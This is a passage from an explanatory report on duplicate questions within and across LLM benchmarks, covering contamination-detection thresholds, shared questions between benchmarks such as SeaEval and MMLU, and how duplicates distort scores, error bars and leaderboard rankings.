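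- "What causes seasons on Earth?" matched an MMLU question that begins "Earth's seasons are caused by".

The researchers count only the desert question as a real duplicate. The two questions about seasons ask for the same fact in different words, so they would be semantic duplicates under the definition in the first section. Precision is therefore one in five or two in five, depending on the definition.

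They also read nine MMLU matches with embedding similarities between 0.75 and 0.85. Three of these paired a question about the largest planet with one about the largest moon, and another paired mitosis with meiosis. Lowering the embedding threshold would have turned these into false positives. At 0.70, embeddings alone flag 18 of the 420 questions against MMLU, compared with one at 0.85 and none at 0.90.

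The study also found, without using a threshold, that 91.4% of the model-written questions are less similar to their closest MMLU question than a typical MMLU question is to its own nearest neighbour in MMLU. Near-copies within MMLU make this a somewhat easier standard to meet.

### Effect on model scores

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, chose thresholds by their connection with model performance. Their method, ConTAM (Contamination Threshold Analysis Method), searches a model's training data for n-grams from each test item. It then calculates an "estimated performance gain", which is the model's accuracy on the whole benchmark minus its accuracy on the unflagged items:

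gain = A(all) − A(unflagged) = q × (A(flagged) − A(unflagged))

A is accuracy and q is the share of items flagged. The method divides this gain by the standard error σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of scores on the full benchmark and N is the number of unflagged items. The result is a z-score, and the method selects the threshold that gives the highest one.

Here is an invented example for a model that answers 740 of 1,000 questions correctly:

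| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Items flagged | 200 | 500 |
| Accuracy on flagged items | 90% | 78% |
| Accuracy on unflagged items | 70% | 70% |
| Estimated gain | 4 points | 4 points |
| Standard error | 1.6 points | 2.0 points |
| z-score | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The loose threshold flags 300 more items than the strict one, but the model's accuracy on these is 70%, the same as on the unflagged items. ConTAM treats the extra items as false positives and prefers the strict threshold.

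Singh and colleagues tested four n-gram measures on 13 benchmarks with seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. Runs of eight tokens generally worked better than longer ones. For PIQA, shortening the runs from ten tokens to eight raised the share of items with any match from 33.8% to 67.9%, and the estimated gain rose too.

The most reliable measure was the length of the longest match divided by the length of the item, which detected a significant gain on ten benchmarks. For the largest Llama model, the best threshold was 0.08 for MMLU and 0.22 for MATH. The threshold had to be above zero because word problems often share meaningless fragments, such as "a mosaic with chips of", with unrelated text.

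This method can mislead when the flagged items are easier. Many web pages give the capital of France, and most models would know it without having seen the test question. A rule that flags questions about well-known facts will therefore show a gain even if the model has memorised none of the test, and choosing the highest z-score favours such a rule. Trying many thresholds and measures also makes a chance difference more likely to look significant. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method could select easy items, and that its results are only correlations.

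In one example from Singh and colleagues, a GSM8K problem asks how many wheels are left after Henry assembles 57 cars and 73 motorcycles, and the training data contain the fragment "cars and 73 motorcycles". The two larger Llama models solved the problem and the two smaller ones didn't. The researchers think this match is probably real contamination. But larger models also solve more problems they have never seen, so we can't tell from these results whether the fragment helped.

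*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) calculates the same gain for MMLU but uses a fixed rule, flagging a question if a web search finds at least 30% of its 8-grams together with the correct answer. This avoids picking the threshold with the largest effect, but easy questions could still account for the gain.

Comparing questions of equal difficulty is a better solution. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares a model's performance on each question with its performance on a paraphrase of that question. This comparison could understate the effect of memorisation, since Yang and colleagues found that training on reworded questions greatly improves scores on the originals. Another option is a new set of unpublished questions. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, gives the example of GSM1k, whose creators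 matched it with GSM8K on the share of people who solve the problems, the number of steps and the size of the answers.

Sometimes no threshold stands out. *WinoWhat* (2025) studied WinoGrande, a benchmark of sentences with an ambiguous reference to resolve. It found no visible connection between how strongly a model preferred the right answer and either the length of the longest match in the training data or the number of times that match occurred. ConTAM would count such matches as false positives, although some could be real copies that didn't help the model. For overlap between two benchmarks, there may be no gain to measure at all, because they can share 100 questions even if no model has trained on either.

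### How much the setting changes the result

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the 350 chemistry problems in *QCBench* with about 5,000 texts from two other science benchmarks and a chemistry training set. They tried several thresholds for an n-gram "confidence" score, which appears from their examples to be the number of consecutive words shared by two texts, divided by eight.

| Minimum confidence | Problems flagged | Reported rate | Example of a match |
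|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 191 | 54.57% | "calculate the number of" |
| 0.6 | 61 | 17.43% | "at the normal boiling point" |
| 0.7 | 13 | 3.71% | "what is the oxidation state of" |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.29% | "the ph of the solution after the" |

The same data could therefore support a claim that more than half of the benchmark is contaminated or that almost none is. Xie and colleagues checked the close matches by hand and concluded that they were not contamination, so even the lowest rate is too high.

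They also varied the fuzzy-matching threshold while leaving the n-gram settings alone. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced the rate from 7.43% to 3.71%, but raising it to 0.9 had no further effect. At 0.7 and above, fuzzy matching found nothing, and all 13 remaining matches came from the n-gram search. When either measure can flag an item, a stricter threshold on one can't remove false matches from the other. Xin's cosine rules had the same problem.

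Reporting several bands makes a result depend less on one cut-off. *Infini-gram mini* calculates the share of a test item's 50-character strings that occur in a large collection of text. It labels the item "clean" below 20%, "dirty" at 80% or above, and "suspicious" in between. If many items are "suspicious", the share of items counted as dirty under a single threshold could vary widely depending on where that threshold is set.

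An overlap figure such as 3.71% means little unless readers know which datasets and which parts of the items the researchers compared, how they normalised the text, and what total the percentage refers to. Readers also need the exact formula and threshold for each measure, the rule for combining measures, and the definition of a duplicate, including whether it covers the same problem with different numbers.

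The error rates matter just as much, as does a description of the examples used to measure them. If there are too many matches to read, a random sample of 100 is enough to estimate precision to within about ten percentage points. Reading some pairs just below the threshold can show some of the duplicates the search missed, but not those with very low scores.

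## Which well-known benchmarks share questions, and why?

Researchers have found many more duplicate questions within benchmarks than between them. When two benchmarks share questions, the copies are usually word for word, which suggests that one benchmark took them from the other or that both used the same source.

### Duplicates within a benchmark

Bordt and colleagues counted duplicate questions when they cleaned their pool of seven benchmarks for contamination experiments. They matched the questions' correct options, first within each benchmark and then across the whole pool.

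| Benchmark | Split | Questions | Removed within the benchmark | Share removed | Removed across benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Training | 33,410 | 29,756 | 89% | 10 |
| ARC-Easy | All | 5,197 | 2,568 | 49% | 13 |
| PIQA | Training | 16,113 | 7,386 | 46% | 6 |
| MMLU | Test | 14,042 | 4,423 | 31% | 15 |
| HellaSwag | Validation | 10,042 | 1,416 | 14% | 3 |
| BoolQ | Validation | 3,269 | 409 | 13% | 2 |

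SocialIQA has questions about everyday social situations, and ARC-Easy has school science questions. The table omits the seventh benchmark, WinoGrande, because its published counts don't match its share of the final pool. WinoGrande lost no questions in the second pass, so omitting it doesn't change that pass's total of 49.

About 44,000 questions remained for the second pass, which left roughly 800 million possible matches between questions from different benchmarks.

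The first-pass figures are probably well above the number of real duplicates. Bordt and colleagues warn that they had to filter some benchmarks very aggressively, especially SocialIQA, to remove every pair that could affect their experiments. The counts therefore depend on both how strict the filter was and how repetitive each benchmark is. Bordt and colleagues don't give their thresholds in the paper.

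One of its near-duplicate examples shows how loosely the filter could match texts. In one HellaSwag text, a woman holds a violin, plays it and stops. In the other, a man standing outside plays a violin and "sets the violin to his side". The events are similar, but many readers would call these two different items.

Even so, most of the duplicates are almost certainly within benchmarks. The first pass removed 45,958 questions from the six benchmarks in the table. If only one in a hundred were a real duplicate, there would be about 460, more than nine times the 49 from the second pass.

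Not all of these duplicates affect published scores. The table counts test questions for MMLU but training questions for PIQA and SocialIQA, so it doesn't show how repetitive the test splits of those two are.

The nearest-neighbour similarities in *Agents-as-Peers* offer a second view of the MMLU test set, and show how it compares with two other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Median | 95th percentile | Maximum |
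|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.641 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| GSM8K | 0.628 | 0.745 | 0.959 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.522 | 0.807 | 0.962 |

A typical GSM8K question is about as similar to its nearest neighbour as a typical MMLU question is, but MMLU has many almost identical questions and GSM8K has hardly any. Word problems tend to resemble one another, so a median similarity close to MMLU's doesn't show that a benchmark contains copies.

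If the 95th percentile holds for the whole test set, about 700 of MMLU's 14,042 questions have a neighbour with a similarity of 0.985 or higher. That is far below the 4,423 that Bordt and colleagues removed, although the two numbers measure different things. A cut-off of 0.985 misses reworded duplicates, but it can also include questions that aren't duplicates. *Agents-as-Peers* compared only the question stems, without the options, so two different questions with the same stock stem, such as "Which of the following is true?", could get a perfect score. The number of real duplicates in MMLU is therefore uncertain, but hundreds seems more likely than thousands.

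### Questions that appear in two benchmarks

Bordt and colleagues' example of a match between benchmarks pairs a question from ARC-Easy with one from MMLU. The ARC-Easy question describes a student playing with a toy boat, which moves towards the shore because the waves transfer something. The MMLU question is just "A wave transfers". The answer to both is "energy". Edit distance on the full questions would probably miss this pair because one is much longer, so the 49 removals could leave out some reworded questions.

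In the second pass, ARC-Easy lost 13 questions and MMLU lost 15, more than any of the other benchmarks. Most of these matches may have been between the two, since both contain school science. The program removed a random member of each pair, so matches between them would lead to roughly equal losses.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* searched more widely, across 31 English and 12 Korean benchmarks. Its program computed an embedding for each question and sorted the questions into six broad domains, such as science and culture. For benchmarks A and B, it then calculated a "twin rate" within each domain D:

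rate(A, B) = |{i ∈ A∩D : max cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) ≥ τ over all j ∈ B∩D}| / |A∩D|

Here eᵢ and eⱼ are the embeddings of two questions, and τ is a threshold of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. For each question in A, the program finds the closest question in B in the same domain. It then counts the questions in A whose closest match reaches the threshold. If A has 200 science questions and 30 of them have such a match among B's science questions, the rate is 15%.

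Comparing questions only within a domain is meant to separate shared content from a shared subject area. It can't do this completely at the lower thresholds. For example, *Agents-as-Peers* had false matches between questions about the largest planet and questions about the largest moon.

At the highest threshold, 0.9, the English benchmarks share 285 pairs of questions. Nearly all of these pairs are identical texts, since the count barely changes between cut-offs of 0.98 and 1.00. Almost all of them come from three combinations of benchmarks. The percentages below are calculated from the number of questions BenchHub includes from each benchmark, assuming that no question belongs to more than one pair.

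| Benchmarks | Shared pairs | Share of the first | Share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeaEval and MMLU | About 100 | 36% of 275 | 0.7% of 14,042 |
| ToolQA and GSM8K | About 100 | 6% of 1,545 | 8% of 1,319 |
| MATH and MMLU | About 80 | 2% of 4,521 | 0.6% of 14,042 |

SeaEval tests models in several languages and cultures, and the questions it shares with MMLU are about civics and general knowledge in the United States. ToolQA tests whether a model can answer questions using external tools, and it shares arithmetic word problems with GSM8K.

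These three combinations account for about 280 of the 285 pairs. The search found only about five pairs among the other 462 possible combinations of English benchmarks, so most of those had no matches at all. The overlap is a serious problem for a developer who trains a model on MMLU's questions and then tests it on SeaEval.

The Korean benchmarks share 103 question pairs with a similarity of 0.99 or more, and about 90 of them come from a single combination of benchmarks. So in both languages, a few combinations account for nearly all the overlap.

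*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* doesn't explain how the shared questions got there. Two people are very unlikely to write 100 identical word problems independently, so either one benchmark copied the other or both copied something else. GSM8K came out in 2021 and ToolQA in 2023, so ToolQA is probably the one that copied. MMLU is also older than SeaEval. MATH and MMLU both date from 2021 and share five authors, who may have used some of the same material twice.

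Most of the overlap these two studies found between benchmarks therefore comes from inherited text. But both used methods that find copies more easily than rewordings. The question about waves and its toy-boat version would be semantic duplicates under a broad definition, but a threshold of 0.9 could easily miss them. The search also treated English and Korean separately, so it couldn't count translations. There may be many more reworded or translated duplicates than either study found.

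### New benchmarks built from old ones

New benchmarks often reuse data from older ones. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these benchmarks, 42.6% reused data from existing ones, almost as many as the 43.3% that included at least some new items written by hand. Another benchmark was the only source for 7.7%, or about 34 of them.

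These figures probably understate how often benchmarks recycle questions, because the review excluded papers that only repackaged older benchmarks or changed them slightly. However, a benchmark that reuses data may not share any questions with its source, since it can ask new questions about the same texts or rewrite the old questions so thoroughly that they pose a different problem. The review is also inconsistent about the main number. Its recommendations give 38.2% as the share of benchmarks that reuse data from earlier benchmarks or human examinations, which can't be right if 42.6% reuse data from benchmarks alone.

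Programming benchmarks show how such a family develops. SWE-bench gives a model a real problem report from one of 12 Python projects on GitHub and asks it to fix the code. *SERA* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified as a subset of these tasks that human annotators checked to make sure they can be solved and that the tests judge solutions correctly. *RealSWE* (2026) then used all 500 Verified tasks and 731 from another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, to build a benchmark with more realistic requests. A model trained on solutions to SWE-bench tasks may have an advantage on both later benchmarks, even if the requests in RealSWE are worded differently.

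A new benchmark that reuses tasks without checking them can also inherit their faults. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 14.1% of the coding tasks, including unclear instructions and tests that reject correct solutions.

A dataset's name is an unreliable guide to where its questions came from. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) combines small versions of existing retrieval benchmarks, which test how well a model finds relevant documents. It lists 23 task names that appear in two to four of those benchmarks. Tasks with the same name can contain different samples of the same original dataset, so they may not share every question. It also excluded 17 names that matched only because different benchmarks had named their tasks after language codes, such as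 "en" for English, even though the data were different.

Relying on documentation causes the opposite problem, because it can miss derived datasets. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), which includes an audit of datasets about culture, counts a dataset as derived only if this is stated explicitly in its paper or code repository. Datasets with plausible but undocumented links are recorded as original. This avoids false accusations of copying, but makes any count of derived datasets a minimum. Comparing the questions themselves can find the undocumented cases, as it did with the civics questions in SeaEval.

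### Examinations and other common sources

Two benchmarks can share questions even if neither team has looked at the other's work. According to Bean and colleagues, 38.2% of benchmarks use human exams or other existing sources. Exams are attractive because experts have already written the questions and settled the answers. But the supply is limited, so teams testing the same subject often use the same exams. The clearest example is the pair of Taiwanese benchmarks that Huang and colleagues had to separate.

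Some Korean benchmarks may also share questions. *KLEAR* (2026) describes two that draw on official examinations. CLIcK has 1,995 questions on Korean language and culture from examinations and teaching materials, and KMMLU-Pro has 2,822 from licensing examinations in 14 professions, including medicine. KorMedMCQA, one of the Korean benchmarks in BenchHub, also uses licensing examinations for healthcare workers. The same medical question could therefore appear in both KMMLU-Pro and KorMedMCQA, although using the same type of examination doesn't prove that they share any.

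One direct check in medicine found little overlap. *SurgiQ* (2026), a benchmark of about 13,000 surgical questions, compared its questions with 206,683 from other sources, including MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical parts of MMLU. A search for shared runs of five words flagged 25 pairs. Most shared only a stock phrase such as "All of the following are TRUE EXCEPT", but some were real copies from collections of surgical examination questions. *SurgiQ* removed 12 questions.

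Twelve questions are less than 0.1% of the benchmark, whereas 36% of SeaEval appears in MMLU. Benchmarks on the same subject don't necessarily share many questions. However, the search would have missed thoroughly reworded questions, and clinical facts are easy to ask about in different words.

Sources can also overlap within one new collection. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) pools examples of harmful "skills", which are packages of instructions that an AI agent can load. It reports 119 texts that occur in more than one source after normalisation, compared with 105 before. One pair of sources shares 90 normalised texts, which account for 73% of the records in one source and 15% in the other. The paper does not infer which source came first, since both could have taken a shared text from somewhere else.

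### Several questions about the same passage

Writing or choosing a suitable passage takes work, so benchmark builders often write several questions about each one. Bordt and colleagues give this as one reason so many benchmarks contain near-duplicates. Similarity scores work badly for such questions, because they are very high if the passage is included in the comparison and can be very low if it isn't.

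The safest approach is to record which passage each question came from. A builder can then keep all the questions about one passage in the same split, and nobody has to infer the connection from the wording later. This only works within one benchmark. If two benchmarks use the same document, their builders would have to publish an identifier for it that others can match.

### Revised and translated editions

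Correcting a benchmark creates a second edition that shares many questions with the first. KMMLU-Redux, which *KLEAR* describes as a refined version of the Korean benchmark KMMLU, has 2,587 questions and is meant to fix problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong answers and questions that reveal their own answers. BenchHub's copy of KMMLU has 30,499 questions. If every KMMLU-Redux question is also in that copy, the shared questions make up all of KMMLU-Redux but only about 8% of the copy.

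If a new edition of a benchmark corrects a wrong official answer, a model that memorised the old answer will gain a point on the old edition and lose one on the new.

Translation produces a larger overlap that string matching barely detects. Global MMLU is a multilingual edition of MMLU, and *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* lists it in Arabic, German, Dutch, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Swahili, Nepali and Kyrgyz. Each version has 14,042 questions, the same number as MMLU's English test set. The eight versions total 112,336 items, but these are mostly the same 14,042 questions in different languages. A model that trains on one version may therefore do better on the others, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment with Chinese translations.

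Benchmarks can also have similar names without sharing many questions. The revised edition of KMMLU described in *KLEAR* comes from Korean technical examinations, not from a translation of MMLU. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics make up 76.1% of KMMLU, according to *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, whereas more than half of MMLU is on the humanities and social sciences. A developer keeping MMLU out of the training data therefore needs to worry much more about Global MMLU than about KMMLU.

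### Templates and familiar puzzles

Some questions resemble each other because their writers followed the same pattern. For example, Yang and colleagues found a pair of GSM8K problems that differ only in names and numbers. Examination questions have their own patterns, such as the stock phrases in *SurgiQ*.

Writers can also come up with the same question independently because it is famous. The 420 questions in *Agents-as-Peers* came from 12 language models, each of which wrote 35 without seeing the others' work. Eleven questions appeared word for word in the output of at least two models. Five models wrote a question asking for the capital of Australia, and six used the classic puzzle about five machines that make five widgets in five minutes. The models also produced six versions of the classic puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball, and seven versions of "how to change a flat tire".

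After a single annotator merged the copies and paraphrases, 346 different tasks were left, so about 18% of the questions were redundant. The rate was 38% for reasoning and logic and 23% for factual knowledge, but only 8% for current events and 2% for creative tasks, probably because there are few classic logic puzzles and almost unlimited subjects for a story. A stricter annotator might have merged fewer paraphrases.

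Model-generated questions could become a more common cause of overlap. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 31.2% of benchmarks already contained items generated by language models. Two teams that ask similar models for "diverse" questions may well get some of the same puzzles without copying each other. The wording will often differ, so a search for identical text would miss most of these duplicates. In *Agents-as-Peers*, only 22 of the 74 redundant questions were exact copies.

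### Agent benchmarks

Much less is known about duplicates in benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. In a typical tool-use benchmark, each task comes with a list of tools, and the model has to choose the right one and call it correctly. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) comes closest to counting duplicates, but it covers tool descriptions rather than tasks.

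Afsar compared the tools in two such benchmarks, BFCL v4 and UltraTool, with those on 195 working servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to external tools. Afsar first measured the share of records that exactly repeat the name and description of another tool in the same collection, then the share of the remaining tools that have a near-match (a TF-IDF cosine similarity of at least 0.70).

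| Collection | Tool records | Exact repeats | Near-matches among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | 8,726 | 68.8% | 16.7% |
| UltraTool | 14,084 | 85.6% | 0.3% |
| Tools on real servers | 2,766 | 0.4% | 2.8% |

The exact repeats are less worrying than they look, because tasks can share a tool and still ask different questions, just as different reading questions can share a passage. If 50 tasks offer the same calculator, its description appears 50 times, even though the model has to calculate something different each time.

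The near-matches on real servers all occur within a single server, where one developer has written a family of similar tools for listing, fetching and creating the same kind of record. In BFCL, nearly all of them are between tools from different tasks. This contrast arises partly because a BFCL task has only 1.8 tools on average after exact repeats are removed, compared with 14.2 for a server. UltraTool has hardly any near-matches, so tool-use benchmarks can avoid repetitive tools.

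The comparison left out seven of BFCL's 20 files because they don't list their tools alongside the tasks. Four of these contain multi-turn conversations, which are closer to what agents do in practice. Afsar knows of no earlier study that measured duplication within these benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues audited 3,337 tasks from 23 agent and tool-use benchmarks, but they judged each task on its own. They looked for faults in the instructions, the computing environment and the scoring, so a task without such faults would pass even if an identical one appeared in another benchmark.

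Counting duplicate tasks across agent benchmarks would require deciding what to compare. Two tasks can have the same instruction but different starting files, or different instructions but the same solution. The SWE-bench family would be a good place to start because each task comes from a particular GitHub issue and the code change that fixed it. A program could find shared tasks by comparing their issue and code-change identifiers, even if someone has rewritten the request.

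## How do duplicates change a score when no training is involved?

Duplicates can distort the score of a model that has never seen any of a benchmark's questions. They give some content extra weight and make the score look more precise than it is.

### Extra weight for repeated content

Suppose a benchmark of 100 items contains the ferry question five times, and two models do equally well on everything else. If only one of them solves the ferry question, it leads by five points, but it would lead by only about one point if the four extra copies were removed.

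For a whole benchmark, the effect of the extra copies is:

change in score = q × (A(extra copies) − A(other items))

Here q is the share of items that are extra copies, and A is the model's accuracy. If the model does equally well on the extra copies and the other items, the score stays the same. In TMMLU+, the Taiwanese benchmark from the first section, 899 of the 23,072 rows are extra copies, so q is 3.9%. Even if a model's accuracy were 20 points higher on those rows than on the rest, they would raise its score by only 0.8 points. That could reverse the order of two models only if their scores were already close.

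Larger changes to the mix of questions affect scores more. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* drew sets of 1,000 English questions in four ways, including at random and to match the mix of subjects in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. On average, a model's accuracy differed by 3.4 percentage points between its best and worst mix. Removing duplicates will usually change the mix much less than switching between these sets does.

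### The design effect

An error bar shows how much a score might have differed with another sample of questions. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For 720 correct answers out of 1,000, the standard error is 1.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 points on either side of the score.

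This formula is wrong if the 1,000 items are really 200 questions with five copies each. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question has in effect taken a 200-question test. The standard error of its score is 3.2 points, and the interval extends 6.2 points either way.

The general case needs one more quantity, ρ, the correlation between a model's scores on two items in the same group. It is 1 if the model always gets both right or both wrong, and 0 if its result on one says nothing about its result on the other. Suppose that n items form groups of m, that each item's score has variance σ², and that different groups are independent. A group of m items contains m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair adds ρσ² to the variance of the group's total:

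```
total for one group of m items      mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²
total for all n/m groups            nσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]
average over all n items            (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]
```

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective number of items, and the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect. If 1,000 items consist of questions that each appear in five identical copies, with ρ = 1, the design effect is 5 and the effective number of items is 200.

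Even exact copies can have a ρ below 1, because many models choose their words partly at random and may solve a question once but not the next time. Miller splits each score into the model's chance of getting that question right and the luck of a single attempt. Copies share the first part but not the second. In his example, where these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first part has a variance of 1/12 and the second 1/6. Two copies would therefore have a ρ of (1/12)/(1/12 + 1/6), or one third. Five copies would have a design effect of 2.3 instead of 5, because repeated attempts average out some of the luck.

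### Clustered standard errors

Groups in real benchmarks differ in size, and nobody knows ρ in advance. A clustered standard error avoids both problems by estimating the correlation from the scores themselves:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different items in the same group, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of items within a group. If a model tends to get both items right or both wrong, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the items in a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

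Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
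| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The MGSM result gives an estimate of how much a translation repeats the original. A ratio of 1.88 means a design effect of about 3.5, which with groups of ten gives a ρ of about 0.28. The 2,500 questions therefore give about as much information as 700 independent ones. That is well above 250, the number of groups, so a model's results in different languages add some information.

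When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the difference between their scores on each question and applying the clustered formula to those differences. This removes the part of the uncertainty that comes from questions that are easy for both models or hard for both. In the ferry example, the five copies form one group, so the five-point lead gets a large error bar.

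A benchmark's builder knows which questions share a passage or are translations of each other, but a matching program has to find the duplicates. If the program misses a duplicate, the error bar will be too small. A false match does little harm, because two unrelated questions add about zero on average to the sum used to calculate the error bar. A fairly low similarity threshold is therefore safer for calculating error bars than for deleting questions.

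The formula tends to underestimate the clustered error when there are too few groups, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that intervals based on the normal distribution, including clustered ones, are unreliable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. The Python package *evalci* (2026) estimates the error by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculating the score each time, which keeps all the copies of a question together.

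### Repeated queries in FUSE

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked their own test, *FUSE*, for duplicates. It measures whether language models could help someone cause harm, mainly with chemistry and biology. One part uses 200 queries to measure how often a model complies and how usable its answer would be.

Jin and colleagues compared all 19,900 pairs of queries by the Jaccard similarity of their eight-character runs. They found no identical queries after normalisation, but counted 38 as redundant at a threshold of 0.80, leaving 162. All 38 came from ProtocolQA, the laboratory-protocol questions in a biology benchmark called LAB-Bench. The 66 ProtocolQA queries form only 28 groups, the largest with 12 members. The other 134 queries, from three other sources, are all distinct.

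They conclude that intervals based on 200 independent queries are too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. This is correct if the score uses just one query from each group. If it averages all 200, the error can be larger, because the group of 12 still has 12 times the weight of a single query. For groups of unequal size, the design effect becomes:

1 + (Σm²/n − 1)ρ

The sum of the squared group sizes in FUSE is 486, so Σm²/n is 2.43. The result then depends on how closely a model's scores agree within a group:

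| Queries in the average | ρ | Effective number of queries | Interval too narrow by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from each group | – | 162 | 1.11 |
| All 200 | 0.16 | 162 | 1.11 |
| All 200 | 0.33 | 135 | 1.22 |
| All 200 | 1 | 82 | 1.56 |

The factor of 1.11 therefore applies to the full set only if ρ is about 0.16. Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar scores, so ρ could be that low, but calculating a clustered standard error would show whether it is.

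Jin and colleagues also say that duplication doesn't shift the averages in expectation. This holds only if models behave the same on repeated queries as on others, which is doubtful when all the repetition comes from one source. ProtocolQA supplies 33% of the 200 queries but only 17% of the 162 groups. If a model refused 10% of the ProtocolQA queries and 40% of the rest, its refusal rate would be 30% over all 200 queries but 35% with one query per group.

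### Two benchmarks with questions in common

If two benchmarks share questions, a model that is lucky with the questions in one will tend to be lucky in the other. Suppose that they have n₁ and n₂ items, that k items appear in both, and that the model's result on a shared item is the same each time. With independent items of equal variance σ²:

```
covariance of the two scores     kσ² / (n₁n₂)
variance of the first score      σ² / n₁
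variance of the second score     σ² / n₂
correlation                      k / √(n₁n₂)
```

The last line divides the covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances. This is the correlation between the two sampling errors for a single model. Applied to the three pairs of English benchmarks with the most shared questions, it gives:

| Benchmarks | Shared items, about | Sizes | Correlation in sampling error |
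|---|---|---|---|
| MATH and MMLU | 80 | 4,521 and 14,042 | 0.01 |
| SeaEval and MMLU | 100 | 275 and 14,042 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K and ToolQA | 100 | 1,319 and 1,545 | 0.07 |

These correlations are small, and the real ones are probably even smaller, because a model can get a question right in MMLU, which gives answer options, and get the same question wrong in MATH, which doesn't. It can also get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

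The correlation between two benchmarks is the geometric mean of the fractions of each that are shared, so it can be low even when one of those fractions is high. Shared questions make up 36% of SeaEval but only 0.7% of MMLU, which gives a correlation of √(0.36 × 0.007), or about 0.05.

Dividing by the size of the smaller set instead gives a single figure of 36%. *ThoughtSource* (2023), a collection of reasoning datasets, uses this "overlap coefficient" to compare the sets of three-word runs in its datasets. The coefficient is better at showing that a small benchmark lies mostly inside a large one, but it doesn't show that the large one is almost unaffected. Anyone reporting an overlap should give both rates and the number of shared items.

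### Averages and replications

Many leaderboards average several benchmark scores, so a question that appears in two of them counts twice. GSM8K and ToolQA have 2,764 distinct questions between them. About 100 questions appear in both. They make up 3.6% of the total but get 7.0% of the weight in an average of the two scores. If a model's accuracy is 20 points higher on the shared questions than on the rest, the double counting raises its average by about 0.7 points.

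Calculating the error bar of the average as if the two scores were independent also makes it slightly too small. If the scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of r, the correct error bar is √(1 + r) times as large. For r = 0.07, it is just over 3% larger.

Repeating a whole benchmark has a much larger effect. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected published scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. For each of eight benchmarks, they added four copies of its scores and ranked the models again. When ranked by a simple average of standardised scores, models moved by an average of 5.9 places.

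Lin and Lin reduce this effect by giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. A benchmark's weight is one divided by the sum of its similarities to every benchmark in the list, including itself, so five identical entries each get a fifth of the usual weight. This weighting reduced the average movement to 0.63 places, compared with 1.95 for the same ranking method with equal weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) develop a more general theory of such weights in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*.

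The correction can increase movement when models have results for different benchmarks, because the original counts for only a fifth of its usual weight even for a model with no scores on the copies. When only a quarter of the models with a score on the original also had scores on the copies, the average movement was 0.76 places with the correction and 0.68 without it. Calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks it has scores on, reduced the movement to 0.15 places. But weights based on descriptions would probably not account for the MMLU questions in SeaEval, because the two benchmarks have different stated purposes.

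Overlap can also make a result look replicated. Suppose a developer finds that a new method raises a model's MMLU score, then reports a gain on SeaEval as confirmation. If the method gained ten points on the 100 shared questions and nothing on the other 175, the SeaEval score would still rise by 3.6 points. Only the 175 new questions can confirm the result, and a score on them has a standard error about 25% larger than a score on the full benchmark. Using MMLU to confirm a gain first found on SeaEval hardly has this problem, since almost 14,000 MMLU questions aren't in SeaEval.

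### Does removing similar questions change rankings?

Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, removed questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks and compared the rankings before and after. Their method removes three kinds of question:

- Easy questions, which all seven leading open models answered correctly with a confidence above 0.8. The method keeps a random tenth of these.
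- Questions that all seven could answer with the same confidence from the options alone, which Gupta and colleagues treat as a sign of contamination.
- Similar questions, which the method finds with embeddings and sorts into clusters. It then removes a random half of each cluster.

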